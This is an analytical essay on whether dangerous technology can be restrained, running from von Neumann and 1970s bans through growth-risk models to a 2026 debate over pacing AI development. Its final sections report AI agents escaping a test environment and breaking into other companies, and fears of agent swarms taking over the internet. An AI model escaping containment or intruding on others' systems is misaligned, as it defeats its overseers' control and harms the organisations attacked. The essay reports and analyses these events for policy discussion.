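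The argument about separation is weaker than it looks, even by von Neumann's standard. He feared dangers that arrive before their countermeasures. If a countermeasure takes five years to develop, an imperfect ban that delays the danger by five years allows enough time, provided somebody works on the countermeasure during the delay. Von Neumann conceded that gaining a few years can matter in military secrecy, but he insisted that a ban on technology would have to last.

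Instead of a ban, he proposed "day-to-day judgment", which he said would require "patience, flexibility, intelligence". A forum post, *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, quotes Scott Alexander's comment that this sounds like "the smartest man in the world admitting he's not sure what to do". The advice has more substance than that, because von Neumann believed that nobody can foresee the social effects of new technology, and if he was right, a detailed plan would be of little use. But it fits badly with his fear about weapons. Judgment takes time, so it can't help against an invention that decides a war before anyone can correct a mistake.

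The historian Steve Heims made a broader criticism in his 1980 joint biography of von Neumann and Norbert Wiener. He objected that von Neumann took the momentum of technology as given and asked only how people could adapt to it. Wiener, by contrast, refused to send an aircraft company a copy of a wartime report that could help it build guided missiles, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his letter of refusal in January 1947. His refusal did not noticeably delay the missiles, which supports von Neumann's view that one objector can achieve little. But von Neumann later chaired the government's missile committee, so he helped create the momentum that he described as unstoppable.

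### Three bans from the 1970s

Three restraints that people adopted between 1972 and 1977 make it possible to check his reasons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoids the problem of separating useful from harmful technology by banning purposes instead of techniques. A member state may keep germs and toxins for medicine, protection or other peaceful work, but may not develop, make or stockpile them as weapons. A vaccine maker may therefore keep a tank for growing bacteria, even though the tank could also be used to grow anthrax.

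Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is easy to hide, and the treaty provided for no inspectors. By the time it entered into force in 1975, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organisation that concealed much of an enormous weapons programme. Von Neumann was right that states would be tempted to cheat and could hide weapons work behind civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit what had happened until 1992.

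The United States, however, did stop making biological weapons, without a world authority to compel it. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, ending a programme that had run since 1943, and nobody has shown that the country restarted it. He gave up relatively little, since his advisers doubted that germs were dependable weapons and the country had nuclear ones.

The convention against hostile environmental modification opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force the next year. It covers only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and does not restrict peaceful weather modification. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. No member is publicly known to have broken the convention, but this is weak evidence that bans work, because nobody has yet learned to steer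 a storm.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, had no legal force. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required safer laboratories for experiments judged riskier.

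| Restraint | What it stopped | What it left alone | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and stockpiling germ weapons | Medicine, vaccines and defensive research | In the United States, since Nixon's decision of 1969; in the Soviet Union, not at all |
| Environmental modification convention | Hostile changes to weather and environment on a large scale | Peaceful schemes and small effects | Since 1978, with little temptation to break it |
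| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | All other biology | Seven months |

The moratorium is the best counterexample to von Neumann's claim about the industrial age. No disaster had occurred, and the scientists who gave up the experiments were the ones who most wanted to do them. But restraint was easier because few laboratories could do the work, anyone who cheated would have had to hide the kind of results that make a scientist's name, and hardly any money was at stake. Above all, everyone expected the pause to end, and people may agree to wait for a technology they would not give up. American officials relaxed the rules within a few years, once the dangers seemed smaller, and in 1982 they approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

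### Relinquishing, reordering and defending

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked people to give up much more in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply, and a small group could make one without rare materials or large factories. He thought the only realistic alternative was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and suggested inspections and an oath for scientists.

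Joy's precedent does not fit his proposal very well, because Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept biological research, while Joy wanted to restrict the knowledge itself. Von Neumann's point about intertwined sciences is strongest against restrictions of that kind. The ease of using these technologies, which alarmed Joy, also makes his remedy hard to enforce, since inspectors can watch a few factories far more easily than thousands of small laboratories. Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. He accepted narrower limits, such as limits on self-copying machines that could survive in the natural world.

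Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 changing the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of *differential technological development* is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom largely accepts von Neumann's view that bans do not last. In his 2014 book he conjectured that if research continues at all, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible. But even if both a weapon and its countermeasure are certain to arrive, it matters a great deal which comes first.

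Suppose researchers will develop a weapon in ten years and a countermeasure in fourteen, leaving society exposed for four years. Slowing all research by a fifth would delay them to 12.5 and 17.5 years and lengthen the exposure to five years. If governments instead delayed the weapon by two years and sped up the countermeasure by two, both would arrive in year twelve and there would be no exposure.

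In a 2023 essay, "My Techno-Optimism", Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for accelerating technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtration against epidemics, provably secure software and tools for checking claims online. He preferred technologies that do not give more power to a central authority. In a follow-up in January 2025, he added an emergency measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

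Both proposals face von Neumann's problem of separating the lions from the lambs, or harmful techniques from useful ones. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders, and a virologist who learns how a virus might escape a vaccine has also learned how to make it do so. Training an AI system to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product, which attracts more investment. Even a pure defence can look like a threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union concluded before they signed the ABM Treaty.

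This objection shows that not all research can be sorted into offensive and defensive, but reordering only requires judging which of the two a project speeds up more. A project that brings the attack forward by one year and the defence by three shortens the period of exposure by two years, although it helps both sides. Some technologies, such as air filters, are easy to judge because they are difficult to use for harm.

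### Risk per year and risk per invention

The example of the delayed weapon shows that slowing all technology can increase exposure to danger. Whether it increases the total risk depends on whether the danger is ongoing or comes from a single event. A world with nuclear missiles on alert runs a risk every year, even if nobody invents anything, so reaching a safer arrangement sooner shortens the period of danger. A risky experiment poses its danger once, and delaying it by ten years doesn't by itself make it safer.

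Suppose a society must get through twenty risky inventions before it is permanently safe, and that this takes fifty years at normal speed. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe along the way under four assumptions. In the last two columns, going faster makes each invention more dangerous, with a risk per invention of 1% at normal speed, 2% at double speed and so on.

| Speed | Years needed | 1% per year | 1% per invention | Inventions riskier with haste | 1% per year plus inventions riskier with haste |
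|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 63% | 18% | 10% | 67% |
| Normal | 50 | 39% | 18% | 18% | 51% |
| Double | 25 | 22% | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| Four times | 12.5 | 12% | 18% | 56% | 61% |

If the risk depends only on how long development takes, faster development is safer. If every invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference. Slowing down helps when haste makes inventions more dangerous, for example because people test them less.

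When both kinds of risk are present, some middle speed is safest. Let *a* be the total risk from the passing years at normal speed, and *b* the risk from the inventions. At *s* times normal speed, the total is roughly *a*/*s* + *bs*, which is smallest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). Here *a* is 50 × 1% = 0.5 and *b* is 20 × 1% = 0.2, so the safest speed is about 1.6 times normal. If the yearly risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the safest speed would be half of normal. In this model, then, either speeding up or slowing down could be safer, depending on the yearly risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

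### A model of growth and existential risk

Economists have developed this reasoning more fully for existential risks, which could end civilisation or permanently ruin its future. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to spend properly on safety. In the paper's model, faster growth during this period raises the risk at first but improves the chances of surviving in the long run.

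Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why speeding up technology in general tends to lower total risk. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also gets richer sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. They expect annual risk to rise and then fall as technology improves (a Kuznets curve), so faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

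*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula from a later version of the model. The annual risk is proportional to

*C*^ε × *x*^β

where *C* is consumption, *x* is the share of output that people consume instead of spending on safety, and ε and β are positive numbers. A simple case shows how this produces the curve. Set both exponents to 1, suppose that each doubling of consumption adds half as much to people's wellbeing as the last, and hold the value they place on survival constant. If a planner then chooses the best balance between consumption and safety, *x* stays at 100% while output is low. Above a certain level of output, which the table sets at 1, *x* falls in proportion to output^(−2/3).

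| Output | Share consumed | Consumption | Annual risk (peak = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 6% | 4 | 0.25 |

Because the risk depends on output, faster growth shortens both its rise and its fall. If the risk peaks at 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole curve is about 18% when output grows by 2% a year and about 10% when it grows by 4%.

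These results concern risk that accrues per year. Goff (2025) explains that the 2024 paper also covers risks that new inventions add and that disappear once a technology is established. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), carrying out the same dangerous experiments earlier does not change their total risk, unless their risk per year rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimenting. In that case, as in the example of the twenty inventions, one rate of growth is safest, and it stays above zero as long as any yearly risk remains. The abstract of the December 2025 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes this rate as "typically positive" and possibly high.

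In the last row of the table, the model's planner has people spend 94% of everything they produce on safety, a share no government has come near even in wartime. *Existential Risk and Growth* says in one abstract that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse the result. A comment in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggests why such failures may be common. Countries pay for dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind a rival, and they may do so however rich they are. A model with a single planner leaves out this rivalry, which is the same enforcement problem von Neumann raised.

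The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version on different grounds. According to a summary of his paper, he thought that technology rather than consumption drives the most worrying risks, and that the model therefore gives little reason to expect richer societies to be safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all sectors speed up together. Their result is a good argument against slowing growth in general, but it is much less relevant to slowing one technology while vaccines, safer reactors and everything else continue, which is closer to what people proposed for AI in 2026.

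### The dispute over the pace of AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause training and that Sam Altman said companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden".

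A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anybody to slow down (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea and added that the world would need such pacing "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

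For Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that point had arrived by 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. And he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed three steps:

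1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

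Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the table of twenty inventions, he believes that haste makes each new model more dangerous. His case depends on companies using the extra time to make the next model safer, since delay alone would only postpone the same risk.

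Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all mean the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people against criminals who use the models, but not against an accident inside a company.

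President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and insisted that whoever wins AI, wins. MeriTalk also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that goes much further than Amodei. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

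David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, made a better argument than the president did. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. According to The Straits Times, Jensen Huang also opposed a slowdown and dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. He heads the chip designer Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if other companies trained fewer models.

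Companies can pause alone, as Sacks said, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. But according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it complained of a "real competitive cost" and of not knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. A company that expects its rivals to continue has good reason to keep its own pauses short. A joint agreement would remove that reason, but competition law might treat it as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

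China raises von Neumann's problem of worldwide enforcement most directly. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That reaction was predictable, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

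But an American slowdown may not need China's consent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies hold a finished model back for another six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they get less reliable the longer the slowdown lasts. Still, von Neumann assumed that whoever breaks a ban overtakes those who keep it, and this is less likely when those behind depend on learning from the leader's models.

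### From a six-week delay to speed limits

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

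The delay is small compared with the speedup it responds to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of a year would still make about 21 months' worth of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued throughout. Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, rose by almost 16% that day.

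The legislation Amodei proposes could have a larger effect. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, as well as a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

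As progress speeds up, a one-off delay matters less, but a wait repeated for every generation of technology matters more. If a new generation takes four months to develop, a 90-day wait makes it seven months and cuts the pace by about 40%. If AI one day reduced the development time to a week, a company could get through 52 generations a year without the wait and fewer than four with it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Most proposals try to make institutions respond faster, whereas this one puts a slow human step back into invention.

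A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how much more capable than people an AI system may become. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. According to UA.News, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, so a standard test would be needed before a common limit could be set.

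Neither proposal was law when the companies made it, and both depend on honest reporting from inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could see on site what a facility is for, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no one to do. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, wanting to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they were promised. Amodei's critics had a new reason for suspicion in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

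Amodei's waiting period would also allow limited exceptions for safety work, according to UA.News. A regulator would have to decide which experiments qualify, and some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and better at building its successor.
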